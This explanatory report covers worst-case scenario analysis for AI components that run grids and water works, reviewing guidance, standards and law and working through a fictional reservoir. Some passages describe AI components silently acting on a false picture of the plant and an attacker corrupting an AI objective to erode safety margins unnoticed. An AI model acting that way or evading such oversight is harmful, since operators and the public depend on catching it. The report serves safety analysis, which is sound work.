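# Worst-case behavioural scenario analysis for AI components in operational systems

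## What operators are being asked to work out

Worst-case behavioural scenario analysis is a way of examining AI that helps to run physical equipment. Power grids, water works, factories and data centres now use AI to forecast demand, interpret sensor readings and adjust equipment, so a single operator may have many AI components to examine. An *AI component* is a part of an operational system that uses a learned model to forecast, classify, recommend or control, together with the software that acts on its output. For each component, engineers write a *worst-case scenario*, which describes how it would behave in the most harmful case the analysis allows, what would cause that behaviour, what would then happen to the water, power or machinery, and what would stop it.

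The wording comes from Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at the firm Greyhound Research. Gogia spoke to the trade press in February 2026 for an article that first ran on CIO.com, Network World's *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own* (2026). Organisations, he said, should insist on a clear statement of "worst-case behavioral scenarios" for each part of their operations that uses AI. He attached three questions:

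- What happens if the component misreads the demand signals?
- How does its sensitivity change if the telemetry shifts little by little?
- If someone has set its thresholds wrongly, which boundary condition keeps it from runaway behaviour?

Gogia considers a team's governance incomplete if the team cannot answer these questions clearly. He reasons that AI becomes part of the control system once it influences a physical process, even indirectly, and that the duties of safety engineering then apply. Many companies, he says, still treat AI in a plant as an analytics layer on top of the infrastructure. This is an analyst's opinion and is not binding, but it is short and specific enough to check a real installation against.

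### The forecast behind the demand

A forecast published the same month by Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, prompted the article. Gartner predicted that by 2028 misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. Its analyst Wam Voster suggested that the cause might be a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal, with no attacker involved. In Gartner's example, a power grid relies on a predictive model to balance generation against consumption. The misconfigured model classifies ordinary demand as instability, and the system responds by isolating parts of the grid or by load shedding (deliberately cutting customers off to protect the rest). Gartner's advice includes an override that only authorised operators can use.

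Gartner's release attached no probability to the forecast and did not explain how Gartner had arrived at the date or how large an outage would have to be to count. CybersecAsia, a trade publication, objected that the warning came in a press release, without the method that a formal study would disclose, and that vendors' marketing easily amplifies such predictions. A longer report does exist. A download page from the security vendor Cyolo, *Gartner® Predicts 2026*, dates the report to 15 December 2025 and lists Katell Thielemann and Voster as its authors, but the extracts there repeat the warning without giving a method. The public case for the forecast therefore rests on the analysts' judgement.

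An earlier forecast is a reason for caution about that judgement. In a release that also quoted Voster, Gartner (2021) predicted that by 2025 attackers would have used industrial equipment to harm or kill people. It also predicted that the financial impact of fatal attacks on such systems would exceed $50 billion by 2023. Nothing publicly reported by the end of 2023 comes near that sum.

CybersecAsia's other complaint concerns the cause. Infrastructure failures rarely originate from AI errors alone, and the greater risk may lie in how companies deploy, monitor and govern the software. In the 2021 shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline in the United States, for instance, ransomware hit the company's office IT, and the operators halted the pipeline themselves as a precaution. Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, told the publication's readers to look at the automated accounts through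 which AI systems reach other software, since one bad setting can spread through them. (Keeper sells software for managing such accounts.)

None of this weakens Gogia's demand much. If the problem lies in governance, an operator that has no answer to his questions is a good example of it. The questions also concern what would happen if a component misbehaved, so an operator can work out the effects of a misread demand signal without knowing whether its probability is one in ten or one in ten thousand. The probability does matter when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

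### Loops, setpoints and telemetry

Gogia's questions require some vocabulary from control engineering. *Operational technology*, or OT, is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. The definition in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US standards institute NIST, includes building automation and transportation systems as well as industrial controls.

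Much of this equipment works in control loops. A sensor measures a quantity such as temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a *setpoint*, the value the operator wants, and sends a command to an actuator, a device such as a valve or motor that changes the process. The sensor then measures again, and the cycle repeats. A household thermostat controls a heater this way. If someone opens a window, the measured temperature falls and the thermostat turns on the heater.

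The loop can correct for the window because the sensor registers its effect, but it cannot correct for an error in the sensor itself. If the setpoint is 20 °C and the sensor reads two degrees low, the heating runs until the room reaches 22 °C, while the display shows the 20 °C that the occupant asked for.

*Telemetry* is the stream of measurements from equipment to the systems that monitor or control it. The raw signal is often a position within a range, which software converts into metres, degrees or bar. Gogia mentions a quiet shift in this scaling as one of the small changes that can alter a system's behaviour. Suppose a technician replaces a pressure sensor that covers 0 to 10 bar with one that covers 0 to 16 bar, and nobody updates the software. At a true pressure of 8 bar, the new sensor sends a signal halfway up its range. The software still converts that signal to 5 bar, so the reading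 is 3 bar too low even though neither the sensor nor the software has failed.

An AI component in or around a control loop may replace the controller, choose the setpoint for a conventional controller, supply a forecast that someone else uses to choose the setpoint, or monitor telemetry for signs of trouble. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists uses ranging from load balancing in local controllers to recommendations for operators across a whole site.

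### What the three questions ask

A *demand signal* is the data from which a component infers how much water, power, cooling or other service people want. That inference can be wrong. A water company can meter the flow leaving a reservoir, but the reading does not show whether customers are watering their gardens or a main has burst. A model that has learned to pump more when flow is high may do so in both cases. To answer Gogia's question about demand, an engineer has to trace the mistake from the signal to the command to the equipment, because a wrong forecast does no physical harm until something acts on it.

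The question about telemetry concerns *drift*, a gradual change in sensor readings, or in the process itself, that makes a model's past data a worse guide to current conditions. Matt Morris, founder of the consultancy Ghostline Strategies, gave Network World the example of an AI system monitoring a pressure valve whose normal readings slowly shift. An experienced manager might recognise the shift as an early sign of a serious fault. Morris doubts that the software would, because all systems change a little in operation and it may class the shift as background noise. An alarm that sounds only when a reading differs by more than 5% from the previous month's average would also miss a steady rise of 1% a month, even though the reading would be more than 12% higher after a year.

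In Gogia's question, "sensitivity" could mean the size of the smallest abnormality the component detects, or how strongly its output responds to a given change in its input. Elsewhere in the interview he speaks of a configuration tweak that alters sensitivity in anomaly detection, and of smoothing that unintentionally filters out weak signals, which suggests he means the first. The second matters at least as much for a component that sets pump speeds or valve positions, so a careful answer covers both.

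A threshold is the value at which a component changes what it does, such as by raising an alarm, starting a pump or disconnecting a line. A wrong threshold makes the component act too early, too late or not at all. Gogia wants to know what still holds in that case. A *boundary condition* here is a stated limit on a physical quantity or on the component's output that must not be crossed, whatever the model computes. *Runaway* is behaviour in which the component's own actions drive the system further from safety until something outside the component stops it.

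In Gartner's grid example, the component could disconnect a region because it has classified normal demand as instability. The disconnection would upset the balance between generation and consumption in the rest of the grid. The telemetry would then show real instability, and with the threshold still wrong, the component would disconnect another region. Each step would follow correctly from the data and the settings, so a check that the software is running as configured would find no fault. Ending the sequence requires an *independent limit*, a protection that enforces the boundary condition without relying on the AI component, its sensors or its software.

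### Advising and acting

Gogia asks for scenarios for every component, including those that influence a process only indirectly. Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, separates what an AI system is capable of from what it has authority to change. In *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* (2026), he argues that the decisive risk comes from authority. His scale runs from AI that supports planning and makes recommendations, through AI that coordinates process units or shapes alarm handling, to AI that directly modifies setpoints and operating sequences. The path from a digital decision to a physical consequence gets shorter as a system approaches direct control.

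When a component only advises, a person remains the last barrier. For example, the model recommends a higher pressure, and an operator decides whether to raise it. Koelemij and Gogia agree that advisory systems still belong in the analysis, because their advice affects which alarms operators take seriously, which repairs they put first and how they understand the limits of the process. For a component that acts, the engineer traces a command to a machine, but the scenario for an advisory component has to include a person who may be busy, may have no other source of information, and may have seen the same system give good advice for months. If that person approves every recommendation, their review adds a delay but very little protection.

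### Stopping, and carrying on wrongly

People usually think of software failure as a crash, in which the screen freezes and the commands stop. For this kind of failure, the operator needs a *fallback state*, the manual or conventionally automated mode the system moves to when the AI component is disconnected. A crash can still do harm if the equipment keeps carrying out the last command it received, but the operator can at least detect the loss of the component.

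A component that keeps running on a false picture of the plant is harder to detect. Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review of research on robots, vehicles and other machines under AI control, calls this a silent failure. He formally defines it as a case where the system authorises a physical action that is not permissible in the true state of the world, or that the evidence available at that moment is insufficient to justify. An action that turns out to be harmless still counts as a failure if the system lacked sufficient evidence for it, so a long run without accidents does not show that a component has been free of silent failures.

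In an example from Or, a warehouse robot travels at 1.2 metres per second, needs 0.25 seconds to react and can brake at 1.6 metres per second squared. It covers 0.30 metres before braking and 0.45 metres while braking, so with a safety margin of 0.20 metres it needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. Because its view is obstructed, it can reliably treat only 0.80 metres as clear. If an out-of-date map shows the aisle as open, the planner proposes the route, a check on the instruction finds nothing objectionable, the motor controller accepts the speed, and the robot drives on without any error message.

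Koelemij reaches a similar conclusion about sabotage. An attacker who has corrupted an AI system's objective may prefer to leave it running, since a series of small, individually plausible changes can use up a plant's safety margin without any visible disruption. The physical process responds the same way whether an attacker, a software defect or an operator caused the deviation, so a worst-case scenario that starts from an honest mistake can also be useful to people who worry about attacks. The lack of visible disruption also limits what an emergency override can do, because somebody has to realise that the component is wrong before they have a reason to use it.

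### A fictional example: the town reservoir

A small fictional component gives the questions something definite to work on. The town, the AI and all the figures are invented.

An AI component schedules the pumps that fill a town's drinking-water reservoir. It forecasts how much water the town will use, reads the current water level from a sensor, and sets when the pumps run and how much they deliver. The pumps follow its schedule unless an operator intervenes. The reservoir has vertical walls, so every metre of depth holds the same volume of water, 500 m³.

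| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Surface area of the reservoir | 500 m² |
| Level the AI component maintains | between 2.0 and 4.0 m |
| Level at which the reservoir overflows | 5.0 m |
| Level at which the emergency reserve begins | 1.0 m |
| Pump delivery | up to 600 m³/h |
| Normal demand from the town | 100 to 500 m³/h |
| Response time | 40 minutes |

*Response time* is the time from crossing an alarm point to when the corrective action takes physical effect. It covers noticing the alarm, deciding what to do, and carrying it out at the pumps. The *margin* is the distance from the present level, or from an alarm point, to the boundary. The AI component and the alarm get the water level from the same sensor.

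## What guidance, standards and law require in writing

The company that runs the fictional town's pumps would find plenty of official advice on what to record about its AI component, but almost nothing that requires it to analyse one particular failure. Official documents are good evidence of what an operator ought to have on file, but not of whether the file is right, because a team can fill in every box on a form and still consider the wrong sensor.

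### The joint guidance of December 2025

The official guidance that most closely matches Gogia's questions covers AI in operational technology (OT). CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, issued it with Australia's Cyber Security Centre and seven partner bodies in the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise operators to establish safe operating bounds for their devices, so that they notice drift or a model change that affects safety. They also advise setting thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for the AI's output. A plant needs both kinds of limit, because a model can perform badly for some time while the water or pressure it manages is still safe.

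Adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for the whole plant to fail. The agencies want operators to add these failure states, and the way to bypass or replace the AI system, to their existing safety and incident procedures. For example, the procedure for a high water level would then list "the AI component is wrong" beside "the valve is stuck". Operators should also keep an inventory of their AI components and everything that relies on them, so that the engineer knows how many scenarios to write.

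In the guidance, the agencies are most cautious about AI that acts directly on equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They advise limiting such control where no human is in the loop. Where AI does change control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to set points where a person must step in. They consider large language models almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions in OT.

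Operators should also know how often the system will raise false alarms, how often it will miss real faults, and how the false alarm rate compares with the rate of real faults. Suppose one reading in 1,000 reflects a real fault, and a detector catches 99% of faults but wrongly flags 1% of normal readings. Among 100,000 readings, it raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about ten alarms in eleven are false. An operator who records only "99% detection" leaves out the proportion of alarms that are false, which affects whether control room staff will still take the alarm seriously a year later.

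All of this is voluntary, as a disclaimer at the end of the guidance states. The agencies do not specify how wide the safe bounds should be, how far accuracy may fall before the plant reverts, or how fast the fallback has to take over. The only figures appear in a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets such as 25% less downtime and an 80% cap on network bandwidth. The omission is reasonable, because a limit that suits a reservoir is useless in a steel works. But two operators could follow the guidance faithfully and end up with very different margins, and an auditor could not tell from the guidance which margin was too thin.

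### A worksheet with scores

*Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), from the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory, is more like a form. It takes electric utilities through five steps, from choosing a use for AI to choosing the safeguards around it. The risk analysis is part of the third step and begins with a score.

A team imagines that the AI system fails, produces wrong outputs or gets worse over time. It then rates the potential consequences in nine categories:

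- loss of service
- duration of the outage
- safety
- damage to operational equipment
- privacy
- loss of critical data
- economic cost
- reliability metrics (the standard measures of how often and how long customers lose power)
- reputation and customer satisfaction

A score of 0 means no impact, 1 means an easily managed impact, 3 means a noticeable impact that needs a significant response, and 5 means serious operational, financial, safety or regulatory implications. The team may use 2 and 4 for cases in between. The team then adds up the nine scores. A use case with a total of 0 to 15 is low risk, 16 to 30 is medium risk, and 31 to 45 is high risk.

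The workbook requires a second part of the form for medium and high risk. The team first sets out decision authority by listing what the AI system will decide, what stays with human operators, and when the system should stop and alert a person, such as at a threshold, in an unusual case or when confidence is low. The team then answers a question close to Gogia's own: what is the worst operational state if the AI fails completely? The answer must include the fallback procedures and the manual work they would involve.

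The form then covers three types of failure: the system may be unavailable, inaccurate or too slow. For each that applies, the team explains how it could happen, what its impact would be and how anyone would detect it. Later pages cover security threats and human factors, such as operators who trust the output without checking it. The last boxes cover safeguards, including a manual override and the name of the person authorised to switch the system off.

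For the town reservoir, the questions about authority are easy because the component schedules the pumps and operators can intervene. Speed hardly matters, since a schedule that arrives a minute late does no harm to a large tank of water, whereas the same delay would make a grid protection system useless. Accuracy is harder, because if the level sensor reads wrong, the component will pump the wrong amount, and the team has to explain how it would find out. The form is useful here because it shows that at present nobody would find out until a customer rang or the reservoir overflowed, since the alarm uses the same sensor.

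### What the total can hide

A team may never reach the second part. Adding up scores lets several small harms outweigh one very large one, as a few test entries show.

| Test entry | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Safety 5, all other categories 0 | 5 | Low |
| Safety 5, economic cost 3, reputation 5, all others 0 | 13 | Low |
| Loss of service 5, outage duration 5, safety 5, all others 0 | 15 | Low |
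| Eight categories at 2, safety 0 | 16 | Medium |

The worksheet's safety category goes up to potential loss of life, so the entry in the top row could describe a component that might kill someone, yet it counts as low risk. The more realistic entry with a total of 13, which allows for a death also affecting cost and reputation, is in the low band too. So is a long, widespread outage that endangers life, if the team scores the remaining categories 0. But a nuisance with small scores in eight categories triggers the deeper questions.

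Jones and colleagues partly address this by not relying on the score alone. Before scoring, the team picks its use case from a catalogue that assigns each one a consequence tier: low, moderate, high or highest. The tiers depend on the kind of harm and on how much time people have to step in. AI that monitors cameras for wildfires is in the high tier, since a missed fire can kill people, and real-time autonomous control of grid protection is in the highest. The workbook also includes questions for every use case, whatever its score, about how the system could fail and what would happen if it became unavailable. If the team can't explain what a failure would lead to, that counts as a red flag.

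A careful team would therefore probably catch the dangerous component with a score of 5, but a hurried one might not. The scoring form has a line for the tier above the table of scores but no rule for cases where the two disagree, and it makes the second part compulsory only for medium and high risk. Requiring the deeper questions whenever a component has a single 5 in safety would close the gap.

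Another weakness, which a better formula would not fix, is that the team gives each use case one score even though it can fail in several ways. The team therefore has to search for scenarios before it scores them. If the town's reservoir overflows, it may soak a field and embarrass the water company, which might score 1 each for safety, equipment, cost and reputation, a total of 4. If the reservoir runs dry, the town has no water for drinking or fighting fires. That might score 5 for loss of service, 3 for duration, 3 for safety, 2 for cost, 3 for reliability and 4 for reputation, a total of 20. A team that considered only the overflow would rate the use case as low risk, even if it added the scores correctly.

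### The laboratory's consequence table

The workbook takes its approach from an earlier report by the same laboratory, *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025; T&D stands for transmission and distribution). That report sets out nine criteria for judging how an AI failure would affect a utility. The workbook reuses most of them but omits "ability to reason about system", which covers how far the event would affect people's ability to understand the system they are running. It still has nine criteria because it splits loss of supply into size and duration. The omission is a pity because the dropped criterion is the most relevant to silent failures.

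Stewart and colleagues took ten kinds of attack on machine-learning systems listed by the security organisation OWASP and described what each could do to each of a set of grid applications. They then ranked the applications by overall consequence. Separately, they ranked the consequences of *not* using AI for some of the same work.

| Use of AI | What manipulated input could cause | Consequence if the AI goes wrong | Consequence of doing without AI |
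|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Premature or missed maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults on the network | A false location, which delays restoration | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous real-time grid control | The grid separates or reconnects when it should not | Highest | Moderate |

The comparison is useful for choosing a fallback state. A utility that disconnects its fault-finding AI goes back to manual work, which may not keep up with a large storm, so disconnection is a poor fallback there. For autonomous control, the ranking favours disconnection.

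These rankings are based on expert judgement rather than measurements, and Stewart and colleagues warn that a "moderate" use in one system may be "high" in another. The columns start from attacks, so a wrong setting or a slow change in demand has no column of its own, although the report lists model drift and forecast errors separately as risks. An engineer can still use the physical part of an entry for a scenario that starts from a faulty instrument.

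Elsewhere in the report, they advise utilities to run "what-if" analyses of the worst AI failures. Their examples are an AI that classifies a major fault as normal and one that fails to forecast a peak in load. This advice is very close to Gogia's demand and came about five months before the Network World article. They also say that every system should have at least a manual override, and that control should pass to operators or to conservative rule-based software when outputs leave the expected bounds or the model signals low confidence.

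### What binds a grid operator in North America

Unlike the laboratory, which can only recommend, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards that become mandatory for the bulk power grid in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Its recent rule-making prompted by AI covers data centres as customers of the grid. The draft rules would apply to computing loads of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above, according to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. NERC took its proposal to FERC in November, as Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. The rules concern how much power a data centre may suddenly drop, so they would not give a grid operator that uses AI to forecast demand any new duty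 to analyse its own software.

The standards that do apply to control rooms are NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which cover cybersecurity. NERC drafted nearly all of them before generative AI became important, and a post on Energy Central, a power-industry website, notes that they contain nothing for or against its use. An AI tool therefore falls under the same rules as any other software on a protected system.

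Regulators have begun to apply those rules. FERC's staff included AI tools' access to protected systems among the lessons from their 2026 audits, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on compliance. The relevant standard, CIP-004-7, covers staff training and who may have access to what. Auditors can use it to ask whether a tool should have been given access, but not how badly the tool could behave with that access.

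CIP-010, the standard on configuration changes, has a gap that matters more for worst-case analysis. It obliges a utility to keep a baseline of each protected system, including its operating system, installed software and security patches, and to authorise changes to that baseline. But Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* explains that when a vendor updates a model, the AI tool may start to behave differently while the baseline stays the same. The update may then never go through the utility's change process, and a signed worst-case scenario written for the old model would still appear current. An operator can guard against this by requiring the vendor, in the contract, to announce every model update, and by reopening the scenario each time.

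Stewart and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that AI was not widely regulated in the electric sector and that standards would not keep pace with its adoption. The CIP standards give little reason to revise that view for the behaviour of a grid operator's own AI.

### Safety standards and the EU AI Act

Makers of industrial equipment already have standards for functional safety, which means ensuring that a protective function works when needed. Those standards depend on engineers being able to specify what the software will do, which is hard with a learned model. CISA and its partners noted in their guidance that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure, and that international AI standards are mostly written for office IT.

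Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, have tried to connect AI with functional safety. Their technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technology by whether engineers can assess it under existing safety standards, can do so only with extra measures, or cannot do so at all. It also distinguishes between AI that makes decisions inside a safety function, AI outside the function that can still affect it, and AI isolated well enough that it cannot. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is the follow-up, with one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. The sorting by use is helpful to operators because adding an independent limit moves a component towards the isolated category. Neither document is binding unless a contract or a regulator refers to it.

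The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a law that classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must run a documented process to identify and reduce known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider must also design the system so that a person can oversee it and halt it in a safe state. The operator, whom the Act calls the deployer, must assign competent people to that oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

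It is unclear whether these duties cover the town's pump scheduler. The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The scheduler might qualify on the second ground, because its failure could make the reservoir overflow. But the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or the people around it and are not necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. On that reading, an AI alarm on the reservoir would be high-risk, but the AI that runs the pumps could fall outside the category.

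Under the text adopted in 2024, the duties for these systems apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so an operator should check the amended text before treating either date as its deadline. Once the duties apply, a provider that learns its system has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure must report it within two days.

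Even then, nobody has to analyse a stated worst case. Under the "reasonably foreseeable" wording, the provider decides how far a sensor might drift or how badly a forecast might miss. The provider is usually a software company, which may know the model well but know very little about the site where it is used, such as the height of a reservoir wall.

### Two laws that fix the case

In some other fields, legislators make that choice for the people they regulate. US chemical safety law is the clearest example. Facilities that hold more than a threshold quantity of certain dangerous substances must analyse a worst-case release, and 40 CFR 68.25 specifies the assumptions they must use.

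The operator starts with the largest quantity in a single vessel or pipe, allowing for any administrative controls that limit how full it gets. For a toxic gas, the operator assumes that the whole quantity escapes over ten minutes. A water works with 1,500 kg of chlorine in one tank would therefore model a release of 150 kg a minute. Unless local records justify less severe conditions, a companion section, 68.22, requires the operator to assume a wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, which together keep the gas concentrated. The operator then calculates how far the cloud travels before it thins to a specified concentration.

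No one has to explain why the tank failed or estimate how likely that is, so no one can dismiss the scenario as improbable. The calculation may include only passive mitigation, meaning equipment, such as a containment wall, that works without human, mechanical or other energy input, and only if it would survive the event itself. Operators may count automatic shut-off valves, alarms and alert staff only in a separate "alternative" scenario, which must be more likely than the worst case.

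This rule applies fairly well to AI components. For the town reservoir, it would mean leaving the model, the level alarm and the operator out of the calculation. The calculation could still include an overflow pipe big enough for the full flow of the pumps, but not an alarm on the shared sensor.

The chemical rule is still a convention. It considers the failure of only one vessel at a time, although an earthquake could break two. This makes the scenario less realistic, but it lets an inspector compare results from two sites, since both rest on the same assumptions.

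EU financial regulators require a test rather than a calculation like the one in the chemical rule. Under Article 10 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, investment firms that trade by algorithm must check once a year that their systems and controls can withstand heavy traffic. They must run one test at twice the highest number of messages they sent and received during the previous six months, and another at twice the highest volume of trading in that period. The tests must not affect live trading.

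Some of the regulation's other requirements correspond fairly closely to an independent limit. Firms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, and must have controls that block orders above a set price, value or volume. Once an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated staff member turns it back on. Real-time alerts must reach staff within five seconds of the event.

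The rules cover trading algorithms whether or not they learn. Their stress test is narrower than the chemical one because it doubles the amount of traffic without changing its content, so an algorithm that misreads prices could pass easily. The test is also weaker after a quiet half-year, when twice the maximum may be less than the traffic on an ordinary busy day.

To test an AI component with a fixed case, an operator would have to change the component's estimate of demand without changing real demand, for example by giving it a demand signal twice or half the true value. Copying the multiplier and applying it to real demand would show only that the town needs more pumps. The town's highest normal demand is 500 m³ an hour, and the pumps deliver at most 600. If demand doubled to 1,000, the reservoir would empty under any schedule, however good the forecast.

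## Finding the scenarios on paper

When a regulator does not specify a worst case, the operator has to identify one, and does most of that work on paper before anyone tests the component. Engineers have three established methods for this, which differ mainly in where the analyst starts. Failure mode and effects analysis starts with a part, hazard and operability studies start with a flow between parts, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis starts with a decision.

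### Starting with a part or a flow

An engineer using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works through a system part by part. The method comes from reliability engineering and begins with a list of each component's functions, or of the steps in a process, according to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which considers how such methods might serve machine learning. For each function, the engineer writes down how it could fail, why, and how that would affect the rest of the system. Many versions then rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings. The product can mislead in the same way as the total on the Cognito worksheet. A rare, easily spotted failure that kills someone might score 10 × 1 × 2 = 20, while a nuisance rated 5 on every scale scores 125.

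The difficulty with an AI component is knowing which failures to list. Valiaveedu (2026) provides a starting set in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*. A prediction can be too high or too low. A detector can miss a hazard, misclassify it, or identify it correctly but fail to raise the alert. A monitoring function can lack proper limits, fail to track changes in the system, or let the system cross a correctly set limit. Misclassifying a hazard can be worse than missing it. In Valiaveedu's example, a ship's system classifies an iceberg as floating debris and speeds up.

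For the town reservoir, an FMEA would cover the level sensor, the flow meter, the forecasting model, the pumps and the alarm. It would soon turn up a sensor that reads low and causes a component to overfill the reservoir. It could easily miss a burst water main, because every part on the list would still work. The meter would measure the flow correctly, the model would correctly predict that the flow will stay high, and the pumps would deliver what the schedule specifies.

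In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of experts from several disciplines goes through a system's flows, such as water or information, and applies a fixed list of guide words to each one. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) traces the method to the chemical industry and to the theory that hazards arise when a system deviates from what its designers or operators intended.

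| Guide word | Deviation at the reservoir | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| No | The level reading stops arriving | The component plans from an old value |
| More | The reading is higher than the true level | The component pumps too little and the reservoir runs low |
| Less | The reading is lower than the true level | The component pumps too much and the reservoir overflows |
| Late | The reading is an hour old | The true level may have moved by a metre |
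| Reverse | Water runs back through the stopped pumps | The reservoir drains while the schedule assumes a steady level |
| Other than | The metered flow is escaping from a burst main | The component pumps water into the ground |

The last row shows both the strength of HAZOP and its dependence on who is on the team. "Other than" prompts the team to ask what else the metered flow could be, but somebody still has to think of a burst main, and a team made up only of data scientists might not.

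### Starting with a decision

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a matter of control. Its main premise is that an accident can happen even when no part is broken. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) write in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that control systems that include AI can create risk even when every component behaves as intended. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the method into four steps.

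The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are the system states that can lead to those losses. For the town, the losses are a lack of water for drinking and firefighting, flood damage, and wasted treated water. The hazards are a water level below 1.0 m, a water level above 5.0 m, and pumping into a broken pipe.

The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. At the reservoir, the operator is at the top and can override the AI component, which commands the pumps that fill the reservoir. The level sensor sends readings to both the component and the alarm, and the alarm alerts the operator. Even a rough sketch shows that the component and the alarm depend on the same sensor.

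In the third step, the analyst asks whether, for each command, harm follows if the controller omits it, if the controller gives it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long. The table applies these four questions to the command "run the pumps".

| How the command goes wrong | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | The pumps stay off while the town draws 500 m³/h | The level falls by 1 m an hour |
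| Given when it does harm | The pumps run harder during a burst | Treated water floods a street |
| Mistimed | The pumps start an hour after the level passes 2.0 m | The level reaches the emergency reserve |
| Stopped too soon | The night refill ends at 2.5 m | The town starts the morning peak with too little water |
| Applied too long | The pumps run at full power past 4.0 m at night | The reservoir overflows an hour later |

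The last step is to explain why a controller would do any of these things. The explanation draws on the controller's process model, which is its picture of what it controls. An operator has one in mind, and an AI component has one in its learned parameters and inputs. The pump scheduler's process model includes two assumptions that are usually true: water leaving the reservoir is water that people want, and the sensor reading matches the actual water level. Barrett and colleagues provide prompts for this step that cover the control algorithm, the process model, the controlled process, the actuators, the sensors and delays.

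Finding scenarios has traditionally depended on the analyst's imagination. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for writing them, partly because newcomers get stuck at this step and partly so that a reviewer can check for gaps.

### Three scenarios for the reservoir

The scenarios below need a few more invented details. The low-level alarm should sound at 1.8 m and the high-level alarm at 4.2 m. The component's forecast relies partly on a meter that measures the water leaving the reservoir.

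**A burst main that looks like demand.** At 2 a.m., with the level at 3.0 m, a main bursts and leaks 250 m³ an hour. The town is using 100 m³ an hour, so the meter shows 350, which is well within the normal range. The component treats this as high demand and raises pumping to 350 m³ an hour, so the level stays at 3.0 m and no alarm sounds. At 6 a.m. demand rises to 500 m³ an hour. The leak brings the total outflow to 750, which is more than the pumps' maximum of 600, and the level falls by 0.3 m an hour. The low-level alarm sounds at 10 a.m. By then 2,000 m³ of treated water has leaked into the ground and may have washed out a road.

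A fixed schedule would have done better. If the pumps had kept delivering the usual 100 m³ an hour, the level would have fallen by half a metre an hour and the alarm would have sounded at about 4:24 a.m., with 600 m³ lost. The component hid the burst by compensating for it. The operator could detect it earlier by comparing the flow at 2 a.m. with the usual flow at that hour. A fixed limit of 500 m³ an hour would not catch it. The right response is to close the valves around the burst. An operator who responds to the low level by asking for more water will find the pumps already at full power. Until someone closes the valves, a cap on night pumping that the component cannot change would help. A cap of 200 m³ an hour would bring the alarm forward to 6 a.m.

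**A level sensor gradually starts to read low.** Dirt builds up on the sensor, and its reading falls a further centimetre below the true level each day. The component keeps the *reading* between 2.0 and 4.0 m, so the true level creeps upwards. After 110 days the error is 1.1 m. The reservoir overflows at a true level of 5.0 m, but the sensor then reads only 3.9 m, so a component that is filling to 4.0 m keeps pumping. At night, up to 500 m³ an hour spills over the wall. This is a runaway, and the high-level alarm cannot end it because it triggers only at a reading of 4.2 m from the same sensor.

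A monthly comparison with a painted gauge on the reservoir wall would reveal the drift at about 30 cm. A float switch at 4.6 m, wired to cut power to the pumps, does not depend on anyone's diligence. After it trips, the operator runs the pumps by hand until a technician has cleaned and recalibrated the sensor. The analyst should also write the opposite case, which is more dangerous. If the sensor reads a metre too high, a reading of 2.0 m means the reservoir is already down to its emergency reserve.

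**An alarm threshold with a misplaced decimal.** An engineer enters the low-level alarm as 0.18 m instead of 1.8 m. Months later, at 6 a.m., an update stops the component from issuing schedules, and the pumps stay off. The reservoir level is 2.0 m and the town draws 500 m³ an hour. A correct alarm would have sounded at 6:12, leaving 48 minutes before the level reached the emergency reserve, just enough for the 40-minute response. With the wrong threshold, it sounds at 7:49. The reservoir is empty at 8:00, and the pumps do not restart until 8:29. At full power they supply only 100 m³ an hour more than the town draws, so restoring the reserve takes five more hours.

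A tester can detect this error by feeding the alarm a false reading of 1.7 m and seeing whether it sounds. Reading the setting off a screen is a weaker check, because the person checking may make the same slip as the person who typed it. A separate low-level switch could start the pumps at 1.5 m without relying on the alarm.

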